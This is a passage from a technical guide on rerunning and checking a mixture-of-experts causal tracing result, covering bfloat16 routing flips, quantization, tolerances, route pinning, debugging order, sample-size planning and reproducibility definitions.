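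Those logits can still change between runs. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in another. The difference between the two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it fell from about 0.125 to about zero. For logits between 16 and 32, 0.125 is the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

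### From a rounding difference to a different expert

Suppose two experts compete for the last place in the top $k$, with router logits of 4.02 and 4.03. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 stores only multiples of 1/32, so both logits round to 4.03125. Converting them to 32 bits afterwards can't separate them, and PyTorch's top-k function doesn't guarantee which of two equal values it will pick. Even if the logits don't tie, a rounding difference in an earlier layer can reverse their order.

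The effect on the layer's output can be large. Suppose a layer keeps two experts, and the first has a logit of 4.5. The first expert gets a weight of about 0.62, and the expert in second place gets 0.38. For simplicity, suppose the first expert outputs 2, while the two experts competing for second place output 1 and −1.

| Expert in second place | Layer output |
|---|---|
| The one that outputs 1 | 0.615 × 2 + 0.385 × 1 = 1.615 |
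| The one that outputs −1 | 0.615 × 2 + 0.385 × (−1) = 0.845 |

The output changes by 0.77. If the selection had stayed the same, moving one logit by 0.01 would have changed it by only about 0.002.

How much a routing flip changes a layer's output depends on the weight of the expert at the cutoff, which is the lowest of the selected experts' weights. Mixtral selects two experts per token, with weights that sum to one, so one flip can replace up to half of a layer's output by weight. Qwen3 selects eight, so one flip can replace at most an eighth. But Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, so near-ties at the cutoff are probably more common.

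Expert-level tracing is especially sensitive to flips. If expert 69 drops out of the top eight in both the clean and the noised run, its rescue in that case falls to zero. If a different expert drops out, the list of active experts changes, so the same seed may draw different controls, which may change the specificity. A flip in an earlier layer also changes the hidden state that layer 44 receives.

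### How often flips happen

*Special Cases*, a page in the documentation for the hooking library TransformerLens, warns about this amplification. It reports that the library's Mixtral logits at half precision differed from those of the default model, and that the absolute error had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is small compared with expert 69's rescue of 0.463, or even expert 6's 0.099. But it summarizes many logits, and a few prompts with a flip could have much larger errors. The page recommends leaving the weights unprocessed and using a higher-precision number format.

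Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate a model's answers and another to train it. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two such programs route the same text to different experts. They used SGLang to answer 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training program, with the same weights. About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem.

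Ma and colleagues then tested whether the flips affected token probabilities. They compared the two programs' probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When they made Megatron use the experts SGLang had chosen, the MoE figure fell to 0.00075. This removed almost 90 per cent of the excess over the dense model, which is strong evidence that most of the excess came from routing.

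These rates are probably higher than those between two runs of the same tracing script, because SGLang and Megatron are separate programs with different kernels and the problems produced long texts. A rerun that moves from Transformers to an inference server is closer to the comparison between SGLang and Megatron.

### 115 cases or 116

Lu and colleagues report 116 active cases in their main analysis and in the comparison with the expert closest in router weight, but 115 in the replays at all four noise levels and in the ranking of expert 69 against the other active experts. They do not state the cause of the difference. Their table of settings gives the noise seed but not the number format, GPU or library version.

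The count comes from the clean run, so a different noise draw can't have changed it. The script counts an expert as active when its contribution is nonzero, so rounding could have made it miss an expert only if all 2,048 numbers in that expert's contribution rounded to zero.

A routing flip in one prompt fits the figures well. Over 128 cases, the gap between +0.463 and +0.459 adds up to about half a logit. Expert 69's mean rescue is +0.513 in the 116 cases where it was active, so losing one average case would produce almost exactly that gap. The rate that Ma and colleagues measured also makes a flip plausible. If a tenth of routing decisions replace one of the eight selected experts, and expert 69 is as likely to be replaced as any other, then it would be replaced in about $116 \times 0.1 / 8 \approx 1.5$ cases between two programs. An expert with a large router weight would be replaced less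 often, because it is further from the cutoff.

That doesn't prove a flip occurred. Small changes across many cases could also add up to half a logit, and an edit to the analysis code between the two tables could have changed the count. Comparing the two sets of rows would show which of these happened.

### What quantization changes

Reordering a sum affects the last digits of a result, while quantization changes the weights or hidden states themselves. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of causal tracing and similar tools on quantized models as still preliminary. Existing studies, mostly on small dense models, give good reasons not to treat a quantized model as the original with a little noise added.

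*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated method that patches one connection in GPT-2 at a time to find the ones that matter for a task. Rounding all weights and hidden states from 32 bits to 8 made the method much less accurate. Many patches changed a value by less than the smallest difference the 8-bit format can store, so the change rounded to zero. Other changes were lost to rounding when the model added them to a much larger hidden state.

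Accuracy recovered when the part under test stayed at 32 bits and the rest of the model ran at lower precision. A similar approach might help with expert-level tracing, but this one was tested on attention heads, not experts. Expert 69's many zero rescues may be a sign of the same loss of accuracy at 16 bits.

Good scores on ordinary text don't show that quantization has left a model's internals intact. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and used one fixed sparse autoencoder to compare its interpretable features before and after. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity correlated above 0.9 with the original. By this measure, 99.1 per cent of features survived at 8 bits, 51.3 per cent at 6 bits and 12.4 per cent at 4 bits. At 7 bits, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved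 by 5.6 per cent, although 18.7 per cent of features did not survive. Duan used the simplest rounding method, and more careful ones should do less damage.

Quantization may harm factual recall more than most abilities. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded hidden values in four dense models to 4 bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by 10 to 23 per cent. The models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three could recall as one that all three could. A quantized Qwen3 would therefore probably lose the more obscure CounterFact records first, and the filter would keep an easier set of facts.

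Sathyanarayanan and Xu used patching on three models to find where quantization harms their ability to look up information in the prompt. The damage passed through a few dozen attention heads, and no single head accounted for it. Some quantization methods round many small values to zero, and this hurt lookup far more than random noise of the same size did. A tolerance based on random rounding differences would be too narrow to cover errors like these.

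The damage also varies between models. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared maps of which parts of an image influenced a classifier. By one method, the maps at 4 bits had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals for one network and only 0.28 for another.

### How much damage passes through routing

Gu (2026) studies how much of the damage from quantization comes from routing tokens to different experts. The paper, *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, is an August preprint by an independent researcher, and it combines quantization, routing and repeated runs in one experiment. Its main model is OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and activates eight per token.

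Gu left the weights unchanged and simulated 4-bit rounding of the KV cache, which stores the keys and values that attention uses to read earlier tokens. The router ran in bfloat16 throughout, but the hidden states it received had already passed through attention that used the rounded cache. Gu compared four runs on the same text.

| Run | KV cache | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | Free |
| B | Quantized | Pinned to the experts and weights of run A |
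| C | Quantized | Free |
| D | Clean | Pinned to the quantized run's routing |

The measure is the loss $L$, which rises when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Run C minus run A gives the total damage. Runs B and C differ only in their routing, so the share of the damage that passes through routing is

$$\frac{L_C - L_B}{L_C - L_A}$$

In one execution, the total damage was 0.0757 and the routing part was 0.0175, a share of 0.231. Run D applied the changed routing to an otherwise clean model, and the loss rose by only 0.0092. That is about half as much as in the quantized model, so the two sources of damage interact.

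When Gu repeated the measurement without restarting the program, the results were identical to the last bit. Across five separate starts, the share had a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.020. A preregistered re-execution gave 0.231. On held-out text, the share was 0.429 [0.330, 0.519].

The re-execution's estimate is four standard deviations below the mean of the five processes. Gu attributes the gap between it and the original estimate of 0.31 to run-to-run variation and the winner's curse, the tendency of a result chosen for its size to shrink when repeated. Neither explains the gap well, because the five processes varied by far less than the gap and their mean was as high as the original estimate.

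The gap seems to come from the total damage, since the routing part averaged about 0.016 in the five processes, close to the 0.0175 in the re-execution. With a routing part of 0.016, a share of 0.313 would imply total damage of about 0.051, not 0.0757. The spread across the five processes therefore understated how much the ratio could vary. Anyone checking a ratio, such as expert 69's 51.4 per cent share of the layer's rescue, should compare the numerator and the denominator separately.

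Gu also tested whether near-ties predict flips. The margin is the gap between the lowest router logit among the selected experts and the highest among the rest. When a token whose routing flipped was compared with one whose routing didn't, the flipped token had the smaller margin 77 per cent of the time. The margin did not predict whether a flip would raise or lower the loss. Harmful flips raised it by 0.043 and helpful ones lowered it by 0.047, so they almost cancelled out. A reproduction's average could likewise match the original's even if many rows changed.

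The main estimate uses only 96 text sequences and simulated rounding. With a real 4-bit cache, the share was 0.194 [−0.111, 0.394], an interval that includes zero, and the total damage was about a ninth of the simulated amount. Gu has not yet released the full code and data. The study measures loss on running text, so the share of 0.313 can't be used to correct factual tracing results.

### Setting a tolerance before comparing

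A tolerance is the largest difference from the published value that a reader will attribute to numerical noise. The reader should set it before comparing the rerun with the published value, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that gives the verdict they prefer. Using the released case IDs and a fixed set of noise vectors prevents differences in the choice of facts or in the noise draws from affecting this test.

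1. Record the checkpoint revision, number format, GPU, number of devices, library versions, experts backend and batch size.
2. Run the same batch twice in one process. The results should be identical. If they aren't, a hook may have stayed attached after the first run, or a kernel may add numbers in no fixed order.
3. Repeat the measurement in about five new processes.
4. Vary the batch size, for example 1, 8 and 32, and mix short prompts with long ones.
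5. Switch the experts backend, for example from eager to grouped_mm, and use a second type of GPU if one is available.
6. In every run, save the selected experts and the margin at the cutoff for every layer. More than half of the routing damage in Gu's study came from flips in earlier layers at tokens whose final-layer selection had not changed.
7. Calculate the mean rescue and specificity for each set-up, and write down the largest difference between any two set-ups as the tolerance.

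For the main Qwen3 figures, each repetition takes 896 runs, so ten repetitions take 8,960 runs, or only about 50 minutes at a third of a second per run. If the means lie between +0.457 and +0.466, the tolerance is 0.009, so +0.455 agrees with the published +0.463 and +0.41 does not. A difference slightly above the tolerance does not prove an error, because the original runs may have used a GPU or library version outside the range tested.

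Individual cases need a wider tolerance than the average. A rescue depends on four logits, two from the patched run and two from the noised run. If each moves by one bfloat16 step of 1/16, the rescue can change by up to 0.25 without any flips. Errors of that size in random directions mostly cancel in the average over 128 cases.

The pattern of differences helps identify their cause. Numerical noise should raise some rescues and lower others, with the largest changes in cases that had a flip or a near-tie. A wrong token position or router weight is more likely to change most cases, often in the same direction, and at every batch size.

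Another test is to rerun the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic, which should reduce numerical noise but won't remove a coding mistake. Storing Qwen3 at 32 bits would take 122 GB, twice the memory needed at 16 bits, so Yuan and colleagues store the weights at 16 bits and calculate in 32. The result is steadier but not necessarily closer to the published value. Because 32-bit arithmetic keeps scores of 4.02 and 4.03 distinct, it may consistently select an expert that the original run did not.

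### When to pin the routes

Pinning makes the model use a recorded selection of experts instead of choosing again. If pinning removes a difference, routing flips caused it. Ma and colleagues pinned the selection but recalculated the routing weights, while Gu pinned both. Pinning only the selection is enough to test for flips.

The clean, noised and patched runs each need their own expert routes. The noise in causal tracing changes the routing as well as the hidden states, so forcing the noised run to use the clean run's experts would undo part of the damage and change the experiment. In the patched run, the routers after layer 44 also have to respond to the patch as they did originally, so they should either compute their routes normally or reuse those saved from the original patched run, not the noised one.

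Whether pinning is legitimate depends on the claim being tested. Lu and colleagues claim that expert 69's contribution restores part of the prediction under the routing observed in each run, and pinning preserves that condition. Pinning can't test their claim that the router selected expert 69 in 116 of 128 cases, because it would force the same count. The released rows also need to list the experts selected in every layer up to 44. If they list only layer 44's experts, a reader can pin that layer but can't remove the effect of routing flips in earlier layers.

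### Deterministic kernels or a reported spread

Batch-invariant kernels remove one source of variation by splitting each sum the same way regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to the SGLang server and reports tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per set-up. When the same prompt was run at different batch sizes, the normal kernels gave three or four different outputs and the batch-invariant kernels gave one. In a harder test that mixed prompts of different lengths cut from one text, the normal kernels gave up to 18 different outputs.

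The deterministic mode was 34 per cent slower on average, while Thinking Machines' original version was 61.5 per cent slower. A 34 per cent slowdown adds about 80 minutes to a four-hour rerun, or $4 at the H100 price above. The bigger obstacle was that, in September 2025, the mode did not yet work with MoE models and guaranteed identical results only on one or two GPUs.

Someone who runs Qwen3 on a single GPU with Transformers may not need batch-invariant kernels, because keeping the batches and software the same usually gives exact repeats. These kernels are more useful on a shared server, where the user can't control the batch size. *DiFR* points out that they produce identical results only with the same model, software and type of device, so they can't make an H100 match an A100.

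Exact repeatability is most useful while you are writing the hooks. If two runs normally agree to the last bit, any change after an edit comes from the edit. For comparison with a published result, the spread across nondeterministic runs is more informative. A deterministic run gives the result for only one order of addition, and Lu and colleagues probably used another. Even if ten such runs all give +0.463, a different kernel might give +0.459 or +0.30.

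The better plan is to debug with everything fixed, then vary the set-up and report the range of each statistic, the number of active cases and the prompts in which routing flipped. For expert 69, a spread ten times the gap between the two published values would be 0.04, far too small to cast doubt on a specificity of +0.400. A spread that size could matter for Mixtral's equal-length comparison, where the interval barely excludes zero.

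## Rerunning the experiment and comparing the results

The main result of the Qwen3 experiment is expert 69's specificity, which depends on the checkpoint, tokenizer, noise, layer patch and expert patches. If a rerun gives +0.25 instead of +0.400, that number alone won't show which of these caused the difference. It is easier to match the intermediate values first, on a few released cases and in the order the experiment produces them.

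### The order of work

1. Pin the checkpoint revision and the tokenizer. Lu and colleagues name the two models in their paper but give no revision. If the scripts don't give one either, the reader has to choose, ideally the revision that was current when the experiments ran. Print the tokens of the prompt, the subject and both answers for a few cases. Mixtral's tokenizer normally puts a start token before the prompt and Qwen3's doesn't, so a script that counts positions from the front can be right for one model and off by one for the other.
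2. Match the clean logits on about ten released cases. These don't depend on the noise or on any patch, so a difference beyond the numerical tolerance has to come from the checkpoint, the tokenizer, the prompt text or the arithmetic.
3. Match the noised logits on the same cases.
4. Match the rescue of layer 44, first on the ten cases and then on all 128 validation cases.
5. Match the rescues of expert 69 and its three controls.
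6. Repeat the discovery sweep, then draw new noise, then add new facts.

Each of the first five steps adds one component, so the first step with a mismatch shows which component to check. On ten cases, steps 2 to 5 take 70 runs, or less than half a minute at a third of a second per run.

The sixth step checks more than the code. The sweep tests whether the selection rule picks the same layer and expert, new noise tests whether the result depended on one set of random draws, and new facts test whether it holds beyond the original prompts. A reader who starts with new noise and gets a lower specificity can't tell whether the effect is weaker than published or the hook is wrong.

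### Matching the noise

Step 3 can fail even when the code is correct. Lu and colleagues seed the noise for each fact with its CounterFact case number, but a seed reproduces the same noise only if the rest of the set-up matches. PyTorch uses different random-number algorithms on CPUs and GPUs, so the same seed produces unrelated noise on the two devices, and its developers don't guarantee that a seed will give the same numbers in every release. Drawing the noise in a 16-bit format can also give different values from drawing it in 32-bit and rounding.

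If the device and the format aren't clear from the scripts, a reader can try the four likely combinations on one case. Each attempt takes a single run, and the right combination should be easy to recognize because unrelated noise usually gives quite different logits. Releasing the noise vectors would remove the problem. For 256 facts with four subject tokens each, the Qwen3 vectors would be about 4 MB at 16 bits.

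The corruption formula needs checking too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites the same 2022 work by Meng and colleagues for its corruption, but its printed formula replaces the embeddings with noise at one standard deviation instead of adding noise at three standard deviations.

If none of the combinations works, the reader can compare only averages. The mean drop in the logit difference under noise is still a useful check on the noise scale. Lu and colleagues report drops of 1.26, 4.91, 5.70 and 6.00 at one, two, three and four times the standard deviation. A mean drop near 1.3 would mean the noise scale is missing a factor of three, but the drops at three and four times the standard deviation are too close to tell apart reliably.

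Mixtral's random pairs of experts bring in a second generator. For each case, Lu and colleagues start a NumPy generator with the seed 100,000 plus the case number and draw eight of the 27 pairs other than the clean one. A reader can avoid the random draw by using all 27, which takes fewer runs, because an expert that was active in neither the clean nor the noised run has a patch vector of zero. If the noise left the selection unchanged, 15 of the 27 pairs contain no active expert and have a rescue of exactly zero. The other 12 contain one active expert and one inactive one, so they require only two different patches. Cases with three active experts across the two runs need five patches, and cases with four need nine. The total is

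$$58 \times 2 + 61 \times 5 + 9 \times 9 = 502 \text{ runs}$$

compared with 1,024 for running each of the eight sampled pairs separately. The exact average won't equal the published baseline, which came from the sample, but the reader can pick out the published pairs from the same runs.

### What a mismatch points to

| What differs | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logits, by a lot, in every case | Wrong checkpoint, missing start token, quantized copy | Revision and token numbers |
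| Clean logits, by one or two rounding steps | Number format, experts backend, GPU | Run at 32 bits |
| Noised logits only | Different generator, noise scale or subject tokens | Noise vector for one case |
| Layer rescue, after noised logits match | Wrong layer or position, or a patch to the hidden state instead of the layer's output | Module name and patched token |
| Expert rescue in most cases, after layer rescue matches | Wrong router weights, renormalization or rerouting | Sum of the experts' contributions |
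| Specificity only | Different random controls | List of control experts |
| A few rows, by a lot | Routing flips | Selected experts in every layer |
| Zeros throughout | Hook never runs, wrong expert number, or noised values patched into the noised run | Length of the patch vector |
| Rescue equal to the whole loss in every row | Noise missing from the patched run | Embeddings in the patched run |
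| Averages only, with matching rows | Dropped zero rows, or relations weighted equally | Number of rows in the average |

Some rescues of zero are normal. The published validation results contain 26 for Qwen3's expert 69 and 54 for Mixtral's expert 6, so a random sample of 32 cases should contain about six or seven for Qwen3 and 13 or 14 for Mixtral.

It is easy to patch the hidden state after the layer by mistake, instead of the layer's own output, because the two vectors have the same length. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) compared the two interventions in nine MoE models, using prompts that asked whether a reasoning step was correct. Patching the hidden state moved the answer more in all 36 comparisons at the same layer and tokens. In a tracing experiment, this mistake would probably make the layer rescues too large in most rows.

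A few large differences among otherwise matching rows suggest that routing has flipped, possibly in a layer after the patch. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced combinations of experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B and tried to predict the change in the gap between two answers' logits. Their baseline used gradients and second derivatives, which describe smooth changes, and its average error on Qwen3.6 was 0.055. When they made later layers keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.0002, while the average effect of a replacement was still 91 per cent as large.

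Most of an expert's effect therefore remained when later layers didn't switch experts, but the switches produced jumps that the smooth prediction missed. In a rerun, a rounding difference could cause or prevent such a jump. If the papers count layers from zero, a patch at layer 44 of Qwen3 can change the routing in only three later layers, while a patch at layer 19 of Mixtral can change it in 12. Xu and colleagues obtained their main results at 32 bits, so those results don't show how often rounding has this effect at 16 bits.

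### Planning a smaller rerun

A reader with limited access to a GPU may want to run fewer than 128 cases. The published intervals give a rough idea of how many are enough to detect each effect in a fresh sample. On a normal approximation, a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so

$$SE = \frac{\text{upper} - \text{lower}}{2 \times 1.96}, \qquad SD = SE \times \sqrt{128}$$

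SE is the standard error of the average, and SD is the standard deviation from case to case. The number of cases that gives an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times SD}{\text{effect}}\right)^2$$

For Qwen3's specificity, the SE is (0.533 − 0.276) / 3.92 = 0.0656 and the SD is 0.742, so the required sample size is (2.80 × 0.742 / 0.400)², or about 27. For Mixtral's, the SE is 0.0541 and the SD is 0.612, so the required sample size is (2.80 × 0.612 / 0.175)², or about 96.

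| Quantity | Published average | SD per case | Cases for 80% power | Power with 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 layer rescue | +0.901 | 0.87 | 8 | over 99% |
| Qwen3 expert rescue | +0.463 | 0.71 | 19 | 96% |
| Qwen3 specificity | +0.400 | 0.74 | 27 | 86% |
| Mixtral layer rescue | +0.457 | 0.72 | 20 | 95% |
| Mixtral expert rescue | +0.099 | 0.45 | 165 | 23% |
| Mixtral specificity | −0.175 | 0.61 | 96 | 37% |

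With 32 cases, a reader can test whether expert 69 beats its controls but not whether Mixtral's expert 6 does worse than its partner. A result near zero on the second test would be very weak evidence about the published figure. Testing the rescue of expert 6 would take 165 cases, more than the original study used.

These numbers are minimums because the calculation assumes that the true effect equals the published average. Over five splits of the same facts, expert 69's specificity averaged +0.344, and an effect of that size would need 37 cases. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but facts of the same type tend to give similar results, so the 32 cases should cover as many relations as possible. The normal approximation is also poor for numbers as small as eight.

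Rerunning 32 Qwen3 cases takes 224 runs, compared with 896 for the full set. On an H100, the smaller set saves less than four minutes, so the full set makes more sense. The smaller set is worthwhile when each run is slow. For example, if each run takes 20 seconds because the weights have to be copied from CPU memory, 224 runs take about 75 minutes and 896 take about five hours.

The power calculation applies only to fresh samples. If the rerun uses the same facts and noise as the original, each new row should nearly equal the released one, and variation between facts cancels out of the comparison. Ten Mixtral cases are then enough to check whether the code reproduces the released rows, but not to determine whether the average specificity is negative.

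### Three ways to compare

The strictest comparison is row by row and requires the original noise. The reader subtracts each published rescue from the new one, then reports how many differences lie within the tolerance, the largest differences, and whether the rows with those differences had a routing flip. Correlation between the published and new rescues is a poor substitute because it would still be perfect if a wrong router weight halved every rescue.

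If the rerun uses new noise or new facts, the reader can compare only averages, and has to choose an acceptable margin in advance that is wider than the numerical tolerance. If one experiment measures Qwen3's specificity on 128 facts and another on 128 different ones, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.093 even if the true effect is the same. With a margin of 0.05, the reader would reject 59 per cent of sound replications.

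A better criterion for a replication on new facts is the smallest specificity that would still support the claim. One option is to require the lower end of the 95 per cent interval to be above +0.20, half the published specificity. If the true value is +0.400, a replication with 128 new facts has about an 86 per cent chance of passing. Half is a judgement, and a reader who would still find a smaller advantage interesting could set a lower threshold. Checking only whether the old and new intervals overlap is too lenient, because a small replication can produce an interval so wide that it overlaps with almost anything.

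The third comparison is whether the selection rule picks the same layer and expert. This comparison works for Qwen3 because layer 44 beat the next-best layer by 0.309 on the validation cases. That gap would be nearly three standard errors even if the two layers' rescues were uncorrelated across cases.

A correct rerun on Mixtral would fail the same test too often. The original experiment would fail it if the validation cases were treated as a replication of the discovery cases, because the discovery cases favoured layer 19 and the validation cases favoured layer 21. Suppose layer 21 really is better by 0.038, the gap Lu and colleagues report. In a fresh sample of 128 facts, layer 19 would still score higher about a third of the time if the two layers' rescues were uncorrelated, and about a sixth of the time if their correlation were 0.8. Choosing layer 21 would also make the expert comparison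 meaningless, because expert 6 in layer 21 is a different network from expert 6 in layer 19.

A Mixtral rerun should therefore fix layer 19 for the expert tests and report the sweep as a curve showing the rescue at every layer. With the original discovery cases and noise, layer 19 should still rank first in the sweep, unless its original lead over the second-ranked layer was smaller than the numerical tolerance.

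### The wider checks in the original study

Lu and colleagues tested the Qwen3 result in several ways besides the 25 repeated selections. In one test, they held out a fifth of the relations, chose the expert using the rest, and measured its specificity on the held-out relations. Expert 69 ranked first all five times, with an average specificity of +0.388 [+0.297, +0.484], which makes it unlikely that one type of fact determined the choice.

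They also varied the noise scale. The share of cases in which expert 69 had a positive rescue rose from 43 per cent at one standard deviation to 66 per cent at three and 67 per cent at four, so the result has levelled off around the published scale. They did this only for Qwen3 and kept the layer and expert fixed, so a different scale might still favour another expert. If the script used the same seed for each case at all four scales, it rescaled the same random vectors instead of drawing new ones.

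The 512-case extension accepted facts with a clean logit difference as low as 0.5 and a drop under noise as small as 0.25. Layer 44 and expert 69 again scored highest on the discovery half. Over the whole validation half, in which only 15 of the 256 facts came from the original set, the layer's rescue was +0.833 and the expert's specificity was +0.360 [+0.239, +0.487].

The discovery half probably contained far fewer new facts than the validation half. Every fact that passes the strict filters also passes the looser ones, and the strict Qwen3 scan stopped after 390 records, too few to supply 512 cases. If the looser scan followed the same shuffled order, it read past that point and collected all 256 of the original facts. Since 15 of them are in the validation half, the other 241 would be in the discovery half and make up 94 per cent of its cases. The second selection of expert 69 would then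 nearly repeat the first, and only the validation figures would be new evidence. The released case IDs should show whether this happened.

The expert-level averages also cover only 137 of the 256 validation cases. Inactive experts probably aren't the reason, because the number is the same for both models even though their experts ran in quite different numbers of discovery cases. Anyone repeating this check will need to find out which 137 cases were used.

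For Mixtral, the looser filters gave a layer rescue of +0.454, almost the same as before, but expert 6's specificity was −0.124 [−0.270, +0.014]. The interval now includes zero, as does the one for the expert's own rescue. Detecting an effect of this size with 80 per cent power, given this much variation, would take about 370 cases rather than 96. Expert 6 still shows no advantage over its partner, but it remains uncertain whether it is worse.

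None of these checks repeated the noise draw. Each fact had a single draw, which determined both whether the fact was usable and what corruption the patches had to repair. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a causal tracing study of how models weigh sources, averaged ten draws per condition at the same noise scale, and *Language-Switching Triggers* also averaged several.

Ten new draws for each of the 128 Qwen3 validation cases would take 7,680 runs, or about 43 minutes at a third of a second per run. This is probably the most useful new experiment for the time it takes, because it would separate variation between facts from variation between draws. If half of the variance in specificity came from the draws, averaging ten draws per case would cut the number of cases needed from 27 to 15 for Qwen3 and from 96 to 53 for Mixtral.

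The reader should keep every case in the average, even if a new draw lowers its logit difference by less than 0.5. The filter kept only facts for which the first draw lowered the logit difference enough, so the average drop will probably be a little smaller with new draws, even if nothing is wrong.

### How much patching results vary in other studies

Changing the corruption method can alter a result more than changing the sample. Zhang and Nanda showed this for GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted each prompt either with Gaussian noise or by swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of patching feed-forward networks peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out and was between a fifth and a half as high.

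Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states it never met in training. In GPT-2 small, attention heads that copy a name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name on normal prompts. After a token swap, they attended just as firmly to the other name, but after noise they divided their attention between the two, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping tokens where possible, but didn't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

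Lu and colleagues corrupted the subjects only with noise. A test with swapped subjects would show whether expert 69 restores a fact or mainly repairs the damage from noise. It would need pairs of subjects with the same number of tokens. A smaller effect under swapping would limit the claim but would not make the original measurement wrong.

*Where To Look?* (2026) shows a similar sensitivity. It traces image encoders in vision-language models and tests whether the parts with the largest causal effect match the relevant region of the image. The correlation was close to zero for most models under both methods of corrupting the image. Changing the method did not alter this general finding, but it flipped the sign for one model, LLaVA-NeXT, from +0.042 to −0.022.

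*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) is the most thorough study of this variation. They found that the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half the average. The tracing results vary more. Based on the published intervals, the standard deviation is about equal to the average for the rescue of Qwen3's layer 44, 1.5 times the average for expert 69's rescue and almost twice the average for its specificity. Some of this difference is expected, because CounterFact's prompts cover many kinds of fact, while Méloux and colleagues used prompts built from a few templates.

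They then tested using such scores to pick out a circuit, a set of connections that together produce a behaviour. They redrew the prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Changing the strength of the noise also changed the circuits. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

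This warning about selection clearly applies to Mixtral's layers. It applies less to expert 69, which ranked first by a wide margin under many different splits. Méloux and colleagues also found their circuits with fast gradient-based approximations, which added further noise, while Lu and colleagues ran every patch.

Averages can vary much less between runs than selections of components do. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports patching experiments with 50 pairs of prompts and again with 100. The median change in the largest effect was 0.010 on a probability scale, and 5 of 119 comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as expected by chance. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) repeated its analysis with four more pairs of embeddings for an invented noun and its plural, and the results were similar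 for all but one patching method.

### Independent reruns

No independent rerun of the Qwen3 result seems to exist as of early October 2026. Searches for the paper's title, for layer 44 and expert 69, and for public code found none, though they could have missed a rerun reported in a paper on another subject. All the checks of expert 69 described above come from Lu and colleagues. The work is very recent, and they will not present it until the end of October.

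Several later studies use related models but address other questions. Athmaram and colleagues steered the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B towards chosen experts. Du and colleagues included the same model among their nine, but they replaced router scores, whole layer outputs and hidden states, and did not patch individual experts. Xu and colleagues replaced individual experts, but in newer models and on multiple-choice questions. Their results make it plausible that a single expert can shift a model's preference between two answers, but none of these studies tests whether expert 69 does so for CounterFact prompts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

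## Judging whether reproducibility is adequate

No independent rerun is available, so readers have to judge how far to trust the Qwen3 result from the documentation that Lu and colleagues provide. Publishers and conferences have standards for judging reproducibility, but most cover only whether someone could repeat the work, and few require anyone to do so.

### What the standards call each check

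The Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms by who repeats the work and whose materials they use.

- Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result with the authors' artifacts. An artifact is a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, such as a script or a results file.
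- Replicability means that an independent group can get the same result with artifacts it developed completely independently.

Older papers use the last two terms the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped them to match usage in other sciences. ACM left the older papers unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper means what "Results Reproduced" means today. Even ACM's archived page for the old version, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), puts the label "different experimental setup" above the definition for the same setup.

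In their 2019 report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine distinguish reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are the same. They define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each obtained their own data. They use "generalizability" for whether a result applies in other contexts or populations. Beyer and Winter (2025), in a tutorial on research artifacts, cite the report to support the claim that work often cannot be reproduced because its artifacts are deficient.

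| Check | ACM's term | National Academies' term |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | No separate term; arguably reproducibility | Reproducibility, if the rows count as input data |
| Rerun | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Reimplementation | Replicability | No exact match: same data, new code |
| Replication on new facts | Replicability, if the code is also independent | Replicability |
| Replication in another model | Replicability, if the code is also independent | Replicability or generalizability, depending on the claim |

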